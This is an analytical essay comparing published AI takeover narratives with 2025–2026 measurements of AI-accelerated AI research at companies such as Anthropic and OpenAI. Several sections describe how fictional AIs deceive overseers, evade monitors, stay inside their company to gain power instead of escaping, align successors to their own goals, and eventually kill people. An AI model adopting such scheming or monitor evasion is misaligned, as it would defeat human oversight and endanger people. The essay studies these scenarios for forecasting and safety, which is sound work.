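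A rough calculation shows where Kwa's date comes from. With the middle values of his ranges, AI could do about 38% of the work in January 2026, and every 17-fold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds that AI can do a given task by about 2.7. Getting from 38% to 99% takes about five such increases. Software efficiency grows about 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Each 17-fold increase therefore takes a little over a year, and AI reaches 99% in late 2031. Kwa's full model, in which research speeds up while ideas get harder to find and the growth in chips eventually slows, gives a median of 2032.

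Ordinary growth can therefore produce a date in the early 2030s, without faster doublings or an explosion. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times what it is today. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

Kwa's result supports the AI Futures Model's dates but isn't a separate test of them, because he took many of his inputs from existing models. He built his model in about 15 hours and couldn't check it properly against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. His model doesn't estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow, since it leaves out the superhuman research taste that drives the last stage of the AI Futures Model.

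### Earlier dates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had measured new models and found that time horizons were still growing fast. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

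After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The difference is about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. New measurements explain much of the shift in his forecast, but up to six months of it comes from his impression of one model.

In August the AI Futures Project tried to make the forecast less dependent on time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder has to be. One follows the growth of coding uplift until engineers work so much faster with AI that a company would rather give up the engineers than the AI. The other relates the leading AI company's revenue to the ability of its models, and uses a guess of what its revenue would be when coding is fully automated. The team gave uplift the most weight because the level that would count as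 full automation is clearer for uplift than for time horizons or revenue.

To the team's surprise, all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said this was some reason for more confidence, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share the rest of the model. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members could have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of a simplified uplift calculation before choosing his uplift inputs. Still, the agreement shows that the date no longer depends only on the disputed curve.

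The team also compared events with *AI 2027* itself and concluded that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, up from about 65% in April. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This comparison covers only the part of the story before AI greatly speeds up research, so it can't show whether the takeoff would be as fast as in the story.

In its takeoff forecast, the August version adds the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Earlier versions had left out this limit, which Ord identified in his argument about the minimum length of each round of improvement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's estimates were still overconfident. In his first published forecast, he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow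 for factors nobody has thought of yet.

The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically possible. The team had previously been inconsistent about this, and some members had been forecasting with that assumption while their documentation implied the opposite. The dates are therefore not predictions of what will happen if governments intervene, as *AI 2040* recommends.

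In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they are starting to train AI to do the whole research process. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. That is only about half a year after his April median for an automated coder, an easier milestone, so he still expects research taste to follow coding quickly, as it does in *AI 2027*. He also asked the government to slow the automation of research by redirecting computing power. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research, and he suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%.

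## Measured speedups in 2025 and 2026

*AI 2027* gives its leading company a progress multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026. Researchers have since tried to measure how much AI helps the people who build it, using randomised trials, surveys, records of finished work and the rate at which new models improve. Their results range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. AI improved a great deal between the earliest and latest measurements, and the methods measure different things, such as hours per coding task, the value of a month's work or the progress of a whole company.

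### Randomised trials

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers working on open-source projects between February and June 2025. They randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts expected cuts of nearly 40%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. But the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

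In August 2025 METR (2026) began a follow-up with 10 of the same programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. As speedups, these are

1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.2 and 1 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.04

Both confidence intervals include no effect at all.

METR thinks these figures are too low because of which programmers took part and which tasks they submitted. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

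*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to allow for the missing tasks and people. This reanalysis raised the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour high speedups. Selection alone therefore probably doesn't explain why staff at AI companies report speedups of several times, although the reanalysis relied on guesses about unobserved effects. Even without selection problems, the trial would measure how fast programmers finish tasks, and programming is only one part of AI research.

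*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which METR tried a different design. Every participant had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

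Everyone in the pilot had AI, so nobody had a reason to avoid working without it. But this means the 1.8 figure compares two models. The uplift over working by hand would be 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, which the pilot didn't measure. The task also has a clear score, unlike much research.

### What people report about their own speed

Anthropic has asked its staff how much faster AI makes them. In September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median answer was 1.25 times. In April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, the geometric mean was 4 times. The AI Futures Project notes that the two groups were different. In September Anthropic chose 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding agent, while the April figure comes from a Slack poll of about 130 people. Very high answers also affect a median and a geometric mean differently. Heavy users would probably report larger gains than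 a broader group, so the change of sample doesn't obviously exaggerate the rise.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, wording and framing.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the project gains little if the dashboard wasn't important enough to build without AI. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording.

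If the same discount applied to Anthropic's 4x, its staff would have produced about 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. This estimate is rough because the respondents were different people with different tools.

Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when programmers in the first trial were slower with AI. METR's own employees, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

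By November 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12 times from internal models, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). The reported speedup minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3 to 11 in a little over a year. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, their answers can still show how quickly the speedup grows. But people may exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows, and Anthropic didn't ask the same people each time.

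### Finished work at OpenAI

Measuring speedups from finished work avoids relying on people's memory. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need for each accepted change, and Epoch totaled the estimates for each day a contributor worked.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Work worth 12 hours or more | Work worth 24 hours or more |
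|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a day, so the last column is a sign of help from AI. The 2% in the first quarter is only about two days of work, so the end of 2025 is a better starting point. The share has grown eightfold in the half year since then.

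Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something simpler. The three models' estimates also varied, and for a typical change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. The study has no comparison group, and Codex is a product, so the study can't show how much faster OpenAI's research goes. The results do suggest that something changed in early 2026, around the time the figures in Anthropic's staff surveys rose sharply.

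### Anthropic's progress in 2026

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives the only public estimate of the pace of AI R&D across a whole company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

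According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

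*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative methods, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check the strongest evidence for them.

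Anthropic's own statements moved in the same direction. In August it said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had already passed 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

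Anthropic's safety policy sets a further threshold, at which AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI helped much. Shortly before METR's assessment came out, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

METR's assessment also includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a different pattern, with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Studies that use only public models can miss an acceleration inside a company for months.

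### How much faster the researchers must be working

A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup in research labour. Cotra estimates that algorithms, which supply only part of AI progress, must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally and can replace each other fairly well, labour must have grown by the square of that speedup:

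2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

She raises this to about 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her guess is close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff report, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure. If labour were a poorer substitute for chips, with the elasticity of 0.7 that Epoch has used, a 2.5-fold speedup in algorithms would take about 12 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

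In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that the measured pace rules out the strongest claims about a shortage of chips. On those views, extra labour would have made little difference, because growth in computing power hadn't sped up. An elasticity of 0.5 would limit research to twice its normal speed, and Anthropic's algorithmic progress may already be faster than that. With 0.7 the limit is higher but still far below the 50-fold speed of Agent-4, so a shortage of chips could slow progress well before research got that fast. Davidson now expects full automation much sooner, but he has raised his estimate of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

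### *AI 2027* against events

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario several times. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities the scenario had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the figure had risen to 70–90%.

Research uplift lagged furthest behind the forecast in *AI 2027*. Its authors now think this is partly because they overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025, when the scenario begins. Benchmark scores and spending were closer to the forecast, but the scenario's plot depends on uplift.

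The AI Futures Project also admitted errors in other parts of AI 2027. Its largest numerical miss was its forecast of how much the public would think about AI. In the mid-2026 section, the Chinese government merges its AI projects and pours resources into them, but the group has seen no sign of this. The fictional company OpenBrain can by then defend itself against major criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees, but the group doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI is secure even against current AI agents. The estimate that Chinese models would trail by about six months was nearly right, since the gap was about seven months by one index.

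In November the verdict on uplift was reversed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's findings to estimate that AI makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure follows from taking 80% of the measured excess:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a figure this high by November was less than 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027 and say METR's assessment influenced them more than any other evidence.

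They calculate that Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario. The lead looks smaller if one converts overall speed into a progress multiplier. In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 2 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027. If algorithms supply half of AI progress, an overall speed of 1.7 means a multiplier of 2.4, which puts Anthropic one or two months ahead. If algorithms supply two thirds, the multiplier is about 2 and Anthropic is roughly on schedule. With METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the multiplier is about 1.6 and Anthropic is several months behind.

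The scenario therefore looks much closer to events than it did in the summer, but whether events are ahead of it depends on which benchmark analysis is used. One assessment moved a whole team's forecasts, but most of its best evidence is secret, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it.

### Extrapolating the speedup

In August the AI Futures Project used a simple calculation to turn coding uplift into a date. It assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an excess that doubles every five months, and full coding automation at an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

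log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

so a company would have an automated coder around May 2028.

Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise. He treated METR's 1.04 as close to a lower bound and also considered the 4 times reported by Anthropic staff and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labour. The doubling time comes from the Anthropic staff surveys. Going from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means a doubling about every two months, but Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

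| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings left | Automated coder if the excess doubles every 5 months | Automated coder if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

Changing the inputs can move the date by up to two years. Starting at an uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 delays it by a year at the slower rate, because the excess over 1 is five times smaller. But 1.2 is the upper result of a trial that began in August 2025, so it is probably too low for a year later. If it was right for the end of 2025, five-month doublings of the excess would have raised it to about 1.6 by August 2026. Using the full model's threshold for full automation, an uplift of 32, adds only three or four months.

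The newer evidence points to the bottom row or below it. If uplift had reached 10 by November, as Cotra's estimate for research labour suggests, only about one doubling would remain, and the date would be around April 2027.

A 20x speedup may not amount to full automation. A reader of the August update objected that a speedup measures what people achieve with AI, which doesn't show what AI would achieve alone. With a 20x speedup, engineers need a twentieth of the time they used to. If AI can't do the remaining work at all, a company that lost its engineers would stop making progress, however large the speedup.

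Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives evidence that AI still depends heavily on people. Naam compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in *AI 2027* with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The scenario's tasks are more than 110 times longer, and OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. Naam takes this as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

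This can be true while research speeds up. An AI that reliably does short tasks can save researchers a lot of time if they divide up the work and check the results. But people would still set the direction, as they do with Agent-2, and *AI 2027* depends on AI taking over that role within months. Naam's data are therefore a stronger objection to the next stage of the scenario than to its account of 2026.

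### Which narratives the measurements can test

*AI 2027* is the easiest narrative to test because it gives a number for each period. In Aschenbrenner's slower timetable, which can also be tested, early automated engineers make progress 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026/27. This matches METR's estimate for Anthropic.

*What 2026 looks like* underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In it, AI hardly speeds up research before the end of 2026, so even a twofold speedup would contradict it. Clymer's story moves too fast. In it, AI takes over research throughout the company well within two years of early 2025, whereas people at Anthropic were still directing the research in autumn 2026. But Clymer meant the story as a worst case, not as a description of the likely pace.

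The measurements also count against the abrupt start of research automation in Cotra's 2022 story, though her argument about deception doesn't depend on it. The 2029 deal in *AI 2040* now looks late, because several of the people who wrote it expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They call for an industry-wide pause first, then an international agreement.

The accounts by Critch, Christiano, and Kulveit and colleagues make no claim about how fast AI research goes in 2025 and 2026, so no measured speedup could contradict them. Karnofsky uses 2036 only to work out how many copies of an AI could run. Gwern's account and Yudkowsky and Soares's each describe one system that changes overnight, and average speedups across a company's staff can't show whether a particular training run will produce such a change.

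## Why the narratives differ

The twelve narratives use different units, and some give no figures. In this table, "converted" marks a number derived from other details in the text, such as the gap between two dates.

| Narrative | When AI takes over AI research | Peak progress multiplier | Successor models | Time from automation to loss of control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2021 | No date | Not stated | Useful | Under 2 years in the fastest version (converted) | Explain a problem |
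| Christiano, 2021 | No date | Not stated | Useful | Roughly 3 years, counted from when the world turns strange | Explore a worse case than he expects |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Marginal help up to the end of 2026 | About 1 (converted) | Absent | The story stops earlier | Forecast |
| Gwern, 2022 | The week the AI escapes | Over 1,000 (converted) | Central | Days | Fiction |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | About 2036, assumed | Not stated | Useful | Not stated | Show that AIs could win |
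| Cotra, 2022 | No date | Over 20, for all technology (converted) | Useful | Not stated | Conditional argument |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Partly in 2026/27, fully by 2028/29 | 10 or more (converted) | Central | A risk, with no date | Forecast and advocacy |
| *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | Not discussed | Not stated | Absent | Not stated | Warning |
| Clymer, 2025 | Soon after early 2025 | Not stated | Central | Under 2 years (converted) | Worst case |
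| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Coding in March 2027, all research by September | 50 in September 2027, 200 in the slowdown ending | Central | 9 months from automated coding (converted) | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No date | Not stated | Useful | Under 3 years (converted) | Warning and call for a halt |
| *AI 2040*, 2026 | Held back by treaty from 2029 | Not stated | Useful, but slowed | The plan aims to prevent it | Recommendation |

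Only *AI 2027* gives its speedup as a progress multiplier. Cotra's figure covers science and technology in general, and Gwern's comes from a single training method, so both are rough guides. Still, the decisive events take about two years or less in all four texts where successor models are central. Where successor models are useful but not central, or absent, the writer usually allows more time or gives no durations.

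The narratives may differ because their writers held different beliefs about AI, wrote at different times or for different purposes, or had different ideas about how an AI could gain power. Comparing texts that share an author or a date helps to separate these explanations.

### One author in 2021, 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo had a leading part in all three dated scenarios, yet they give research automation very different roles.

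Research automation is missing from the 2021 scenario mainly because the text stops at the end of 2026. Kokotajlo's unpublished chapter for 2027 already included a takeoff. New evidence explains less of the difference between the 2021 and 2025 scenarios, since Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI moved only from 2029 to 2027 between the first scenario and January 2024, when work on the second began.

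Evidence changed Kokotajlo's reasons. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that by early 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. He thought companies had done little training on such tasks, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also expected AI to master every benchmark he knew of by 2026 or 2027.

The forecasting models had less influence on the story. Lifland said that moving the takeoff to 2028 or making it half as fast would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones, but otherwise the models mostly explained dates already in the story.

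The 2025 and 2026 narratives differ mostly because they have different purposes. Superintelligence arrives more than twelve years later in *AI 2040* than in *AI 2027*. Two or three of those years come from a later forecast, and ten come from what *AI 2040* recommends.

While the team was still working on the new scenario, Lifland agreed with his interviewer, Daniel Filan, that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* had mostly forecast what governments would do and been hopeful about alignment, whereas the new scenario would be hopeful about governments and forecast the technical work. For the earlier scenario, the team had tried to write an ending with a slowdown much longer than a few months, but couldn't make the politics believable. The new scenario is a recommendation, so its governments can do what the writers would like them to do.

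### Three texts from early 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, Clymer's story in February and *AI 2027* in April. Much the same public evidence was available for all three, yet AI research by AI drives events in Clymer's story and *AI 2027* and doesn't appear in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The narratives drew on somewhat different evidence, because a scenario keeps assumptions from when its authors started it. Lifland said the team gave OpenBrain a clear lead in *AI 2027* because OpenAI seemed to have one in early 2024. The race was closer by the time of publication, but the team kept the lead because changing it would have affected the whole story. A year's difference in evidence can explain a detail like this, but not why Kulveit and colleagues left out an intelligence explosion.

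*Gradual Disempowerment* may leave out fast AI research because of its purpose. According to the paper, most work on existential risk from AI responds to two dangers: people misusing AI, and misaligned AI acting suddenly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. The paper aims to describe a danger that doesn't depend on either. Leaving out fast AI research strengthens its case, because a reader who doubts the intelligence explosion can still accept the argument.

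Clymer wanted to describe a worst case, while Kokotajlo's team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Even so, in both stories an AI automates research inside a company that can't read its thoughts, becomes superintelligent and then takes over. A story's purpose therefore doesn't settle the role research automation plays in it. These two are alike because in both a single AI system gains power over everyone else.

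### Two routes to power

An AI system that sets out to control the world needs a large advantage over people and other AI systems. Faster research is a convenient way for a writer to give it one, because the AI improves in months while everyone else stays roughly where they were.

On AXRP, Lifland explained why Agent-4 seeks this advantage inside OpenBrain instead of escaping. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would have few chips and would fall behind the AIs still at the company. It might also be caught, and the more widely it spread, the more likely people would be to notice and unite against it. An AI that stays can keep using its company's chips, and if its advice is good, the company may let it make nearly all the strategic decisions within months. Officials would then start to rely on it too, so it could end up directing the most powerful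 people in the world.

The argument assumes that Agent-4 can give its successor the goals it wants. If it couldn't, the next model would replace it whatever it did, and Lifland thinks this would be the best reason for an AI to escape. Both kinds of story fit his reasoning, since Agent-4 can align Agent-5 and doesn't escape, while Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable escapes when it can't yet improve itself without changing its goals.

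Filan asked why AIs should find alignment easy when people find it so hard. Lifland thought the difficulties were probably related, but that Agent-4 would put perhaps 1,000 times as much high-quality thought into the problem as human researchers could. He also thought it might be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to instil new ones, but he was more confident about the extra effort. The extra effort is a plausible reason for AIs to do better than people, but it doesn't show that they would succeed at the first attempt, as Agent-4 does.

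In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people can lose influence without any AI system getting far ahead of the others. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If companies replace workers one job at a time, people lose the influence this money gives them.

The process has its own feedback loop. If people expect AI to take over a skill, they and their employers invest less in learning it and more in AI, which makes the skill scarcer and AI more necessary. Companies that employ people must also follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance that have no equivalent for AI. Neither the feedback loop nor these rules depend on AI improving itself.

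The two routes would be more alike if several companies were equally advanced. Filan suggested that if three companies were tied, each company's AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland said that rival companies could check one another and that their AIs could watch for rogue systems, although a government might still favour one company. He also expected small leads to matter more as AI improved, because chips are worth more to whoever has the best model. If he is wrong about that, a world with three equal companies would look more like *Gradual Disempowerment* than *AI 2027*.

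### Removing research automation from each story

To see how much a story depends on research automation, we can suppose that AI can do every other job but people still do all the AI research. Models would then improve at about their past pace, while chips kept getting better and more plentiful. The loss of control might still follow, come later, or not happen at all.

| Narrative | Result | Reason |
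|---|---|---|
| Critch | Follows | Competition between companies drives the story |
| Christiano | Delayed, perhaps avoided | People get more time to find better ways of judging AI systems |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Can't tell | The story stops before any loss of control |
| Gwern | Fails | HQU is itself an automated search for better algorithms |
| Karnofsky | Follows | Hundreds of millions of ordinary workers are enough |
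| Cotra | Delayed | Alex still deceives people and speeds up other sciences |
| Aschenbrenner | Delayed | A decade of progress takes a decade |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Follows | AI replaces people, whoever builds it |
| Clymer | Fails within two years | U3 becomes superintelligent through self-improvement |
| *AI 2027* | Fails as told | People would have to design Agent-4 and Agent-5 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Follows | People lose before Sable redesigns itself |
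| *AI 2040* | Already partly removed | The treaty prevents a fast intelligence explosion |

In this test, a takeover can still "follow" at a later date. Karnofsky's argument needs an AI that can do a skilled person's job, and people might take longer to build one without AI's help. Yudkowsky and Soares's story is a borderline case because Sable gets past Galvanic's monitors by improving its own way of thinking during the overnight test. If that counts as AI research, this test rules it out, and Sable might never escape.

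Removing automated AI research would change *AI 2027* the most. People would have to do the 118 years of research between a superhuman coder and superintelligence themselves. More chips would shorten this, perhaps by a lot, but not to nine months. OpenBrain would be left with something like Agent-3, which companies would install everywhere, and people might slowly lose the ability to check what it did. The story would then resemble *Gradual Disempowerment* or Christiano's.

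*AI 2040* comes closest to a version of this test by the writers themselves. Kokotajlo thinks a catastrophe would be much less likely under its plan than in a continued race. Slower research is part of the reason, but it's unclear how much it contributes, because the plan also requires companies to publish their methods and gives safety researchers ten more years.

### Beliefs about chips

A writer who thinks chips will hold back AI research should expect a slower takeoff. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander separates limits on AI progress, such as too few chips for experiments, from limits on automating the economy, such as the need to build factories and get permits. If both are severe, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the extra chips to improve a little more, so the takeoff lasts decades.

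*AI 2027* treats only the limits on the economy as severe at first. Alexander expects small gains in how well researchers use their chips to add up and then compound, producing superintelligence in a data centre while the world outside has hardly changed.

Beliefs about chips affect the order of events. In *AI 2027*, people lose control in late 2027 and AI builds its robot economy over the next two years. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI takes over the economy and people lose control as a result. On AXRP, Lifland said the AIs in *AI 2027* wait until 2030 to kill people because they need factories and power plants that can run without human workers. He said the team had no strong view about how long that should take.

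Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but he doubts that the factories would be built as fast as it describes. His best historical example of fast industrial change is Willow Run, a bomber plant that Ford built for the American government in the Second World War. Three years after the government asked for it, the plant was producing a bomber every hour. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence makes a comparable change in one year.

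Beliefs about chips don't explain which texts centre on research automation. *AI 2027* assumes a severe shortage of chips for experiments, which slows the story but doesn't change its plot. Kulveit and colleagues take no position on chips for research, and their argument doesn't depend on one.

### What a dated story asks of its writers

Writing a story period by period forces the writer to say how fast things happen, which explains why *AI 2027* has so many numbers and Critch's stories have so few. The method doesn't explain why research automation drives the plot of *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo also wrote his 2021 story period by period, and it contains almost no research automation.

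The format does affect how likely the story as a whole can be. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely outcome in any single month is that it doesn't happen. Over three years, though, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

so a writer who always chose the most likely month would end up with an unusually quiet three years. Lifland thought that the team had probably included too few strange events, partly because each one gives critics something specific to call absurd. The AIs' goals show the same difficulty. The team chose one particular set, though they gave it perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

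### Median, most likely or worst case

Clymer's pace is a worst case, so a slower forecast doesn't contradict it. *AI 2027* is harder to interpret, because 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median by the time the scenario came out. In Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the scenario, Alexander wrote that the team kept the date partly because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as the fast end of what the team expected, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

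The choice of year also affects the speed of the takeoff, and a story with an early date is likely to have a fast one. Lifland thinks that if a company automates coding soon, it is a sign that coding took less computing power and fewer new algorithms than people feared, and that the remaining steps to superintelligence probably take less too.

In the same AXRP interview, Lifland gave his own median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence as two years, and his 80th percentile as ten years or a little more. A scenario at the slower end would leave room for laws, strikes, elections and several generations of models from rival companies, so the same people could have written a very different story using the same model of AI progress.

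Lifland said he doesn't write scenarios with slow takeoffs because they are harder to analyse and feel less urgent, since people would have time to deal with them later. This is a sensible way for a small team to spend its time. But the published scenarios cover fast takeoffs in detail and slow ones hardly at all, so they make fast takeoffs look more typical of the team's beliefs than they are.

### The exchange with the authors of *AI as Normal Technology*

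The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also from April 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about how fast the world would change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to have profound effects, but only as people and institutions adopt it over decades. Their argument with the *AI 2027* team shows which beliefs a story of rapid change depends on, though their essay isn't a takeover story.

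In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team says self-improvement is its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The team expects a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce AI that overcomes the obstacles they describe. The essay treats this as a side issue.

Much of the reply concerns how fast people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that courts and hospitals still mostly use simple statistical tools decades after better ones appeared. The team answers that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful institutions. According to one study, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospitals. The team also argues that the intelligence explosion requires only AI companies to adopt AI quickly, and that these companies are lightly regulated,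 skilled with the technology and already using their own latest models.

The other dispute is about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can master chess in hours by playing itself, but that self-driving cars took two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The team replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It takes this as a sign that AI needs too much data, which better algorithms might fix, rather than a sign that the real world limits how quickly AI can learn. This is a good answer for driving but less convincing for drug trials or economic policy, where people also have to wait for results.

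Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". They hadn't discussed self-improvement much because they considered it less important than he did. They argued that many limits on powerful AI lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also thought AI was nowhere near improving itself. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI started to improve itself.

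They also explained that they don't write scenarios because they think detailed ones make sense only to people who already believe that technology determines what happens. In their view, societies have many chances to influence the outcome, so a single dated story can't show how open the future is. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. They call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about its social effects mostly got the direction wrong, a criticism he has accepted.

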